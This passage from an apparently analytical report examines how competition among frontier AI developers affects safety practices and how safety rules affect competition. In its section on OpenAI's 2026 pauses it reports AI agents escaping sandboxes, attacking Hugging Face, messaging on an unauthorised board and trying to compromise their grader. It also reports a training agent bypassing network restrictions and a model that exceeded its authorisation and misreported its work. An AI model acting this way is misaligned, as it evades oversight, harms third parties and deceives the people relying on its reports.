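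### How frontier AI differs

Frontier AI has some features of the industries where competition did harm. Customers notice wrong answers more easily than skipped safety tests, so developers may be tempted to improve accuracy and neglect testing. English hospitals did something similar in the 1990s, when they shortened waiting times, which buyers could see, and neglected aspects of care that buyers couldn't observe. If a developer gains from releasing first, it also has a reason to hurry, as structural biologists do when they compete to publish first.

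Fixed prices improved English hospitals' incentives by removing a way to profit from worse care. The equivalent for AI would be a rule requiring every developer to test before release, as in the model by Choi and colleagues. Developers could still compete on price and usefulness, and on safety to the extent that customers can see it.

Independent audits of AI developers, such as those planned in Illinois, could have the same problem as garages and rating agencies. If a developer can choose and pay its auditor, auditors may compete by being lenient. A public body could reduce this risk by assigning the auditors, or by repeating a sample of their audits and banning auditors that miss serious problems.

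The other industries are poor guides to how large any of these effects would be in AI. Gaynor and colleagues had up to 133 hospitals for their study of heart attacks, and their result still changed when other researchers controlled for more factors. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and they compete in much the same market, so researchers cannot easily find a comparison group that faced less competition.

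Catastrophes are also too rare for researchers to measure risk by counting them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that more competition doubled the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 2%. The chance of having none in five years would fall only from 95% to 90%, so researchers could infer almost nothing from five years without one about whether competition had doubled the risk. Hospitals can learn from thousands of deaths, and even the nuclear industry has decades of minor failures that engineers know how to interpret. Researchers could use near misses in AI the same way, but developers have only recently begun to report them under binding rules, and nobody knows how well small incidents predict large ones.

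Safety tests for AI models are less mature than the tests used for cars, reactors and aircraft. An exhaust test measures pollution directly, and a regulator can repeat it. A test of an AI model can reveal a dangerous ability, but it cannot prove that the model has none, because a better prompt or additional software may bring one out later. Inspectors check reactors and aircraft against standards that engineers developed over decades, often after accidents. An AI regulator that copied those inspections would still lack much of the knowledge they depend on.

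## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

AI developers leave some direct evidence of how they respond to rivals. They publish and revise their own safety rules, and outsiders can sometimes see how long they test a model, when they release it and what makes them stop. The published rules now depend more explicitly on what other developers do.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

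OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which lists dangerous abilities that a model might acquire and the safeguards the company plans to have in place by the time it does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of danger. A model at the High level could make an existing threat much worse, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during its development.

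In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, saying that if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics soon objected to the clause.

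OpenAI's argument is about marginal risk, the danger that one company's model adds to what already exists. If criminals can get the same help from another model that lacks safeguards, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. Polborn's earlier model has a similar logic, because in it one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. But the argument holds only if the rival's model is about as capable and as easy to obtain as OpenAI's.

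OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits the damage. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 10 and a rival's score 4. The clause lets OpenAI drop to 5. If the rival had the same clause, it could not respond by dropping to 3, because it would already be less protective than OpenAI. So two companies with this clause cannot keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But a rival without the clause could still drop to 2, and OpenAI would then be allowed to drop to 3.

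In a footnote to the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It promised to acknowledge the risk and to press the US government for regulation, but it did not promise to stay safer than the rival. The rest of the policy was stricter, and Anthropic said it would pause training if a model became capable enough to need security the company did not yet have.

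Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

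The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the spirit of the stricter recommendations only in certain situations, mainly those involving highly capable models.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead |
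| Every close rival can make such an argument | To delay until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs |
| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| Rivals are close and at least one has weak safeguards | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

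The last row covers the dangerous situation described in the racing models, and Anthropic has left itself the most freedom there. It would lose the most by promising to wait in that situation, and by its own reasoning the promise would also achieve the least.

The change was smaller in practice than the loss of the pause commitment suggests. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. However, Anthropic weakened its promises about future models. For example, security meant to withstand most attacks by leading state hackers became a recommendation for the industry. In return, Anthropic began to publish reports on the overall risk from its models, and it aims to have outsiders review them.

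Anthropic has also narrowed a planned safeguard without mentioning rivals. On 14 May 2025 it dropped the requirement that its next security standard protect against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that Anthropic narrowed the standard to meet a release date.

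In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, the framework acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. Even so, Google DeepMind tightened the framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in the newsletter frontierrisk, describes a higher standard of security against misuse and a new requirement to assess some risks earlier.

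Laws that punish a company for breaking its own framework may not cover its voluntary commitments. Anthropic handles requirements such as California's in documents separate from those commitments. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for the Californian and European rules, but some of its internal practices go beyond what those rules require. A developer can therefore weaken a voluntary commitment without changing what a regulator can enforce.

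### Time for testing and missing reports

Evidence on how long developers test their models comes mostly from staff and outside testers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones, and that people familiar with the process blamed pressure to release quickly. The Decoder also mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

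Both accounts could be true. OpenAI's framework of the same month calls for automated tests that suit more frequent releases, with slower investigations when its internal safety group wants more evidence. Automated tests can do in an hour what once took a team a week. But outside experts who look for unexpected dangers can't speed up their work as easily, so a shorter schedule probably does the most harm where nobody knows in advance what to test for.

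Some developers have also released models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its first report on the model about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without a separate report, saying it was not a frontier model. The Indian Express later reported that Chinese developers publish safety tests for only 3.6% of their model releases. A company that publishes no report may still have tested its model, but without reports customers cannot reward the companies that test properly.

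### Whether rivals bring releases forward

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has linked release dates to competition. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best, Altman welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, he declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about ten days later. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red was not why the model came out that week.

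Anthropic waited to release its first model because it was ahead. It trained an early version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead. In March 2023, it explained that it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, which means that a rival's release had removed a reason to wait. The decision fits Anthropic's current policy, which promises more caution when the company has a clear lead.

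Before launching GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up the race among AI developers. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months and publicizing it more quietly would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI published this advice with the model, so it knew about the predicted effect when it chose the launch date.

Launches by different companies often fall close together, but that is weak evidence that one causes another. If each developer released eight models a year on random dates, a given release would have a 26% chance of falling within a week of one by a particular rival, and a 71% chance of falling that close to one by at least one of four rivals. Developers also wait for the same new chips and prepare for the same conferences, which could bring their launches closer together. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a database of models with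 their publication dates, which could show whether launches cluster more than chance would predict, but not whether a company had planned to test for longer.

### Staff who left

People who resign can describe pressures that outsiders don't see. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, announced his departure in January 2025. He said that even a responsible developer is pushed to speed up when its rivals can cut corners.

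Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, though he did not single out competition.

These accounts come from people who knew how decisions were made, and several gave up valuable jobs. But people who think their employer handles the pressure well rarely write public letters saying so, so the resignations are not a measure of how common the concern is. After the incidents of July 2026, a wider group of more than 1,000 technology workers petitioned the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, as AFP reported in ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). They evidently doubted that their employers would slow down on their own.

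### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI provides the best evidence that a frontier developer can stop while its rivals continue. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the isolated computers running them while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that graded them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

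OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from working in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet, then restarted the work piece by piece. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

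A second problem arose in the same weeks, when OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. Its framework called for a halt to development at that level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and the company had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework eleven days later. Much of the work on Astra had stopped, but some training and testing continued under new controls. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether those controls met the framework's standard.

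OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and had strengthened its protections against misuse. Competition may have hurried that work, or the engineers may have finished it without being rushed, and the public record doesn't show which.

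OpenAI paused again later that month. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI permanently ended that training run. According to the incident report quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, it also suspended all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that the pause lasted 11 days.

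These pauses count against the strongest version of the racing argument, in which no company can risk stopping unless its rivals stop too. But they were short, and OpenAI began both after its own systems had failed in ways that could embarrass it or expose it to lawsuits. They show that a company can pause for a few weeks after a serious accident, despite competition. It would be much harder for a developer that has had no accident to wait six months for better tests.

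### Other costly precautions

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The announcement came a day before the company's annual developer conference, when a new model would have attracted the most attention. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in telling users what work it had done (The Citizen, *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*).

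Customers would notice those faults. A business that lets an AI agent handle its files does not want the agent to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back, as the provider does in Tsoy's model, where businesses pay for an AI system's mistakes. The decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a danger that would harm only outsiders.

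Developers say that business customers want safety. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in December 2025 that no customer asks for a less safe product. She has an interest in saying so, and customers who want safety may only want products free of faults that would hurt them.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This was the first step in a proposal by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier AI development. According to Holland & Knight, an organisation such as METR would have access similar to an employee's, check whether the company follows its safety procedures and report incidents as they happen. The proposal is modelled on bank supervision, in which government officials work inside large banks.

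Embedded evaluators can expose a company to criticism, but they do not by themselves delay a release. Without an agreement among rivals, a company would therefore probably find them easier to accept than a long pause. They could also make the company's other promises more believable, which matters because in the racing models one company's restraint affects its rivals only if they believe in it.

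Observers disagree about how to weigh Anthropic's choices. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin listed conduct that worried him, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, the weaker scaling policy, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with decisions that had put Anthropic at some disadvantage, including its support for California's SB 53, very aggressive filtering of biological questions, a delay to its Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

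Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each of these. Mowshowitz thinks they did cost Anthropic a lot, but that other considerations left it little choice in several cases. The comment about second place poses a problem for the policy of being cautious when in the lead, because a company that believes it must lead in order to be safe has a reason to race for the lead first.

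### Scores for safety practices

Safety indices compare companies more systematically. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on matters such as risk assessment and governance. Between the December 2024 and December 2025 editions of its index, Anthropic rose from C to C+, Google DeepMind from D+ to C, and OpenAI from D+ to C+. By this measure, the leading companies improved during a year of fierce competition, though their initial grades were low.

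The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores how much companies disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025.

Neither trend is easy to interpret. Both projects changed their questions and the companies they covered between editions, so scores can change even when companies' practices don't. The experts also rely heavily on what companies publish. A developer could improve its grade by writing a better framework, even if it gave its testers less time. Disclosing less about its training data could lower its grade without its models being any more dangerous.

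### Why the record cannot settle the cause

A trend in safety work does not show what a company would have done without rivals. Suppose a hypothetical developer spends 100 hours on safety testing for a model in 2024 and 300 hours in 2026. If it would have spent 500 hours in 2026 with no competitor close behind, then competition reduced testing even though testing tripled. If it would have spent only 200 hours without rivals, then competition increased testing.

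Every frontier developer has rivals, so there is no developer without competition to compare them with. Competition also grew at the same time as other things that affect safety. More capable models need more testing, which could explain both the longer frameworks and the delays of 2026. Public attention grew too, and by the autumn the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. A developer that became more careful in September may have been responding to the regulator, its customers or what it had learned from its own accident.

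Companies also have an interest in blaming competition when they drop a promise, because it makes them look better and supports requests for common rules or for permission to coordinate. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He may well have been right, but a company that found its promise inconvenient would have had reason to say the same. Anthropic has also given other reasons for its new policy, including that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid.

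The most useful missing data are internal dates: when each model's training ended, when testers first got access, which release date the company had planned and when it changed that plan. With these dates, researchers could study how surprise launches such as DeepSeek's R1 affected testing. If, for example, developers cut planned testing from 60 days to 40 for models that competed directly with R1, but didn't change their plans for other models, competition would be the likely cause. Researchers would also need a count of the serious faults that users found after release, to tell whether the shorter testing was only faster or also worse.

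OpenAI's pauses could also help measure the first-mover advantage, which is only an assumption in the racing models. Researchers could make a first estimate from records of how many business customers switched to another developer while OpenAI held back its models, and how many later returned. Developers and cloud providers keep such figures confidential, but competition authorities routinely demand similar ones when they examine a merger.

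## What safety rules do to competition

Competition affects how careful AI developers are, and safety rules affect how many developers compete. Strong rules adopted to make competition safe may leave little of it if they are much harder on small companies than on large ones.

### Why the same rule costs a small company more

Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed, so it doesn't grow with sales. A developer writes its safety framework once, and it has to test a model before release whether the model will have a thousand users or a billion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 million, and 0.1% for one with revenue of $10 billion. If both had 10% profit margins before the rule, the small developer goes from a profit of $5 million to a loss of $5 million, while the large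 one's profit falls from $1 billion to $990 million.

Costs that grow with use don't have this effect. If monitoring customers for misuse costs 1% of revenue, both developers pay 1%. Overlapping laws make the problem worse because each one adds legal work, the cost of which is mostly fixed. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

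### What European privacy law did

The best measurements of how a rule changes a digital market come from studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, enforceable since 25 May 2018. It limits how companies collect and share personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors when a page opens, so the researchers could see which ones each site used. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that appeared to be in France.

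One week after the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration rose by 17%, which mostly benefited Google and Facebook. The increase did not depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, which suggests it came from the sites' own choices. Johnson and colleagues think sites may prefer a large vendor because it has a better product or is more likely to obey the law. A rule can therefore favour large companies even if complying costs small ones very little.

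Overall, concentration and the number of vendors had both returned to their old levels by the end of 2018. But in advertising, which regulators scrutinised most, concentration rose by 25% in the first week and was still 6.3% above its starting point at the end of the year.

The study has no control group, because websites outside Europe also changed how they treated European visitors. Websites had been adding vendors for years, so the later figures may understate the law's effect. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have brought vendors back when they saw nobody was punishing them.

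Websites with few European visitors cut more vendors than those with many. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a website with little business in Europe risked a large penalty for a small gain. The EU's AI Act also ties fines to worldwide revenue, which could give a developer with few European customers a reason to stay out of Europe.

The effect on phone apps was much larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. NBER's summary of the study, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, reports that the number of successful new apps also fell by more than 40%, so the law seems to have deterred good apps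 almost as much as bad ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the long-run benefit of apps to consumers fell by about a third, not counting the value of better privacy.

These results are an imperfect guide to AI safety rules. The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, including a one-person app business, whereas the main rules for frontier AI cover only a few developers. The GDPR also restricts the data that small vendors need from other companies, but a safety test does not cut a developer off from chips or training data. Many app makers earn so little that a modest cost can drive them out, while anyone who can train a frontier model has already raised a lot of money.

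The websites' preference for large vendors is probably the result that applies best to AI. A bank choosing an AI model may pick a famous developer to limit its own legal risk, even if the law exempts smaller developers from every duty.

### What AI safety rules cost

Compliance appears to cost frontier developers little compared with building a model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that the strictest rules then under discussion for general-purpose models would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model, or $35,000 to $670,000 for a $50 million model. The Future Society used this estimate to argue for stricter rules, and it analysed a draft that differs from the final law, so the figures are only a rough guide to what developers pay now.

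The AI Act imposes different duties on high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that each such system would cost about $600,000 to bring into compliance and another $100,000 a year. A start-up with revenue of $1 million could hardly afford that. The Act may therefore entrench large companies more in the market for applications than at the frontier, where people worry most about entrenchment.

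The evidence on American rules is weaker. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) examined official estimates of the cost of complying with changes to California's privacy rules and with a federal reporting rule, but not with the later laws on frontier models. He considers such estimates notoriously unreliable. When he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play compliance officers and estimate the hours needed, they predicted much higher costs than the officials had. A chatbot's guess is poor evidence too, but the gap shows how uncertain the official figures are.

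The fines under the state laws are small relative to a large developer's revenue. California's stop at $1 million per violation, and New York's at $3 million for a repeat violation. An earlier version of New York's bill allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each repeat, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.6% of revenue. A company that cared only about profit would pay the fine rather than spend much more to comply with a single duty, unless it expected many fines or a damaged reputation. Laws with such low penalties are unlikely to drive companies out of the market, but for the same reason they may not improve safety much.

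### Thresholds that spare small developers

Lawmakers can protect small companies by applying a rule only above a certain size. The frontier AI laws measure size by the number of calculations used to train a model, by the developer's revenue, or by both.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on large-scale risk | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | Assess and reduce the risks |
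| California's SB 53, all frontier developers | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Publish a report with each new model |
| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | The same developers, if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Also publish and follow a safety framework |

A start-up with ten employees is unlikely to reach any of these thresholds. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that only five to eight companies fall under California's law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The law counts affiliates' revenue, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains,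 so a small developer may lose its exemption if a large company buys it.

A fixed computing threshold becomes less accurate with time because cheaper computing will bring more small developers above it. The EU's code of practice, which tells developers how they can comply with the Act, has a safety chapter meant for 5 to 15 companies. The think tank interface calculated that about 33 models would exceed the threshold, though the two numbers are not directly comparable because one company can have several such models. The Commission can update the EU's threshold. In California, a state department recommends changes every year, but the legislature has to adopt them.

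Thresholds can also miss dangerous models. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has warned that computing thresholds could catch harmless systems and overlook risky smaller ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. DeepSeek's R1, for example, performed about as well as OpenAI's best model when it came out. DeepSeek built it on a model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion pieces of text. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each piece of text, so training that underlying model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The Commission can still designate a model below its threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it.

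This gap makes the rules less effective against racing, because an exempt developer close behind the leaders can still release early, like the unregulated rival in the release game by Choi and colleagues. Exemptions do little harm if the exempt developers are years behind.

### How scrutiny of large companies can help newcomers

An exemption saves a small developer money and may also help its model catch up. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company and a newcomer that compete on how useful their AI models are. Each company decides how many of its training examples to label with the most useful answer and how many with the safest one. The two answers differ, so training for safety makes the model less useful. Regulators and the public watch the established company more closely, so it has to do more safety training.

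In the simplest version, the established company has unlimited data and the newcomer faces no safety requirement. If the established company uses a share s of its examples for safety, its model falls short of the most useful one possible by an amount proportional to s², and more data cannot close that gap. The newcomer's model falls short only because its data is limited, by an amount roughly proportional to N^(−ν), where N is the number of examples and ν is about 0.34 for language models. The newcomer therefore catches up when N reaches a level proportional to s^(−2/ν), or about s^(−5.9). If public pressure makes the established company raise s from 10% to 20%, the newcomer needs only about a sixtieth as much data to match it.

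The newcomer's advantage shrinks if it also has to meet a safety standard. Each time the gap between the two companies' standards halves, the newcomer needs about 8 times as much data, or about 15 times as much once the standards are fairly close. If the established company has little data, the newcomer gains nothing from laxer standards and needs roughly as much data as its rival.

The model shows that safety rules need not protect large companies, but its newcomer gets ahead by being less safe. A government that keeps the newcomer's exemption gains a competitor and accepts more risk. The model also leaves out the chips, money and customers that a real newcomer would need in addition to data. The newcomer's advantage disappears if safety and usefulness go together, as they do for a travel agency's chatbot, which is both less safe and less useful if it gives wrong advice about refunds. A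 government could avoid the trade-off by having a public body test every highly capable AI system at public expense, which would hold small developers to the same standard without adding much to their costs.

### Project Glasswing

A safety measure that a company adopts voluntarily can also favour large businesses. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to release it to the public, because the model was better than almost any human at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company instead gave access for defensive use to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free use.

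Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in a system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and lacked safeguards that could reliably block dangerous uses. Early access would let defenders repair their software before attackers had the same tools. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, thought the risks were credible and the restriction was a reasonable trade-off.

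Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket that the project could break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American ban on agreements that restrain trade. Members planned to share technical information and best practices, which might lead them to behave alike in the market. They also got a head start on their competitors. Google could use Mythos to secure products such as its browser, while many of its competitors had no access. The security company CrowdStrike was a member, but smaller security companies were left out. A court might treat these exclusions as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders, which can be illegal whatever its effects.

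Singh adds that AI companies have exaggerated dangers before. OpenAI at first held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, but the large-scale harm it had warned of did not follow the model's release. Singh recommends that the companies ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department would state whether it planned to challenge the project. The department could then insist that members share only security information and use Mythos only to protect their systems, not to improve their products.

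The claim about a joint refusal depends on who chose the partners. A company acting alone can generally choose its customers, and Anthropic's announcement presents the selection as its own decision. The Section 1 risk would be greater if Anthropic and the partners had agreed to keep the partners' competitors out. The clearest sign of the partners' influence is the confidentiality terms, which they asked for. But one of their concerns was that attackers might target them, according to *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026). In May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could share findings and tools with other companies, governments or the public, as long as they disclosed flaws responsibly.

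In June, Anthropic also invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries to use the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first 50 or so organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A week later the company released a public version with safeguards against its use in cybersecurity, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026). US export controls then interrupted access to the next version, Mythos 5, until the government let Anthropic restore it for some American organisations. Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

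Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) for the latest version of the model, down from $25 for the first. It also compares the model with OpenAI's rival GPT-6 Cyber.

This record fits the security explanation better than the theory that Glasswing was a cartel. A cartel would try to keep its membership small and its prices high, but here the membership grew and the price fell by about two-thirds, although competition from OpenAI may have contributed. Still, Anthropic chose the first partners, and they had a head start of up to six months over businesses that could not get in. So a sincere security measure can still shift business towards large companies. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects, which would at least take the choice of members away from a company with a commercial interest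 in it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics believe that large developers ask for safety rules to get rid of competitors. David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks compared a federal AI regulator to the department of motor vehicles, the American office that licenses drivers. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval while Chinese developers went ahead. The chair of the FTC also spoke of "moat-digging" in the 2026 dispute over a joint slowdown.

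Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, makes the case in more detail in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). In June Dario Amodei proposed that the federal government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller argues that only rich companies could afford the tests and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex compliance rules. He says businesses that now use open models would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic. He compares the proposal to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic copies.

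Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt developers below a certain revenue or training cost, and he said he wanted to leave room for open-weight models. Kahn adds that restaurant chains probably comply with regulation more easily than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

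The exemptions answer most of Miller's argument about start-ups, but not his argument about open models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer add safeguards or close a criminal's account, and users may be able to remove the safeguards it came with. An open model could therefore fail a safety test that an equally capable closed model would pass. That would be reasonable if the danger is real, but it would still remove a competitor that Choi and colleagues expect to make a race less likely. *The “Safety” Cartel* also points out that a company that helps to set a safety threshold can influence when its competitors' models will pass.

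The largest AI companies have mostly opposed strict rules, which they should support most strongly if the whole industry were using regulation to hold back smaller competitors. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a strict California bill that the governor vetoed. The trade group CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, said that the EU's code of practice imposed a "disproportionate burden" on developers, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign the code, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it. AI companies have also pressed for a federal law barring states from passing their own AI laws, Wharton reports. A single national law could help small developers by sparing them the cost of complying with many state laws, but blocking state laws without replacing them would mainly benefit the large developers that those laws cover.

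The lobbying that Vipra and Korinek describe fits the charge better, because Google and Microsoft wanted the EU's rules to fall on the often much smaller companies that adapt their models.

Anthropic has been more favourable to regulation than its main rivals. It supported SB 53, and in 2024 it concluded that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed the costs. Its support could be an attempt to exclude competitors. But a company in a race also has a selfish reason to want common rules, because they can raise every company's profit without driving anyone out, as in the release game.

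The kind of rule a company supports is some evidence of its motive. A company trying to get rid of small competitors would want expensive duties that apply to everyone, while one trying to escape a race would want duties that bind its closest rivals and would lose little by exempting the rest. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, so Anthropic's support for it looks more like an attempt to escape a race. Amodei's proposal to let the government block releases is harder to judge, because its effect on competitors would depend on which models need approval, who pays for the tests and how the tests treat open models.

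## What competition law lets AI companies agree about safety

Competing developers that want to escape a race could agree to test for longer, without waiting for a safety law. In the release game by Choi and colleagues, such an agreement can raise both companies' profits and make a catastrophe less likely. It might also be illegal. Competition law lets AI companies do a lot of safety work together, but it gets stricter the closer their agreements come to determining what they release and when.

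### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

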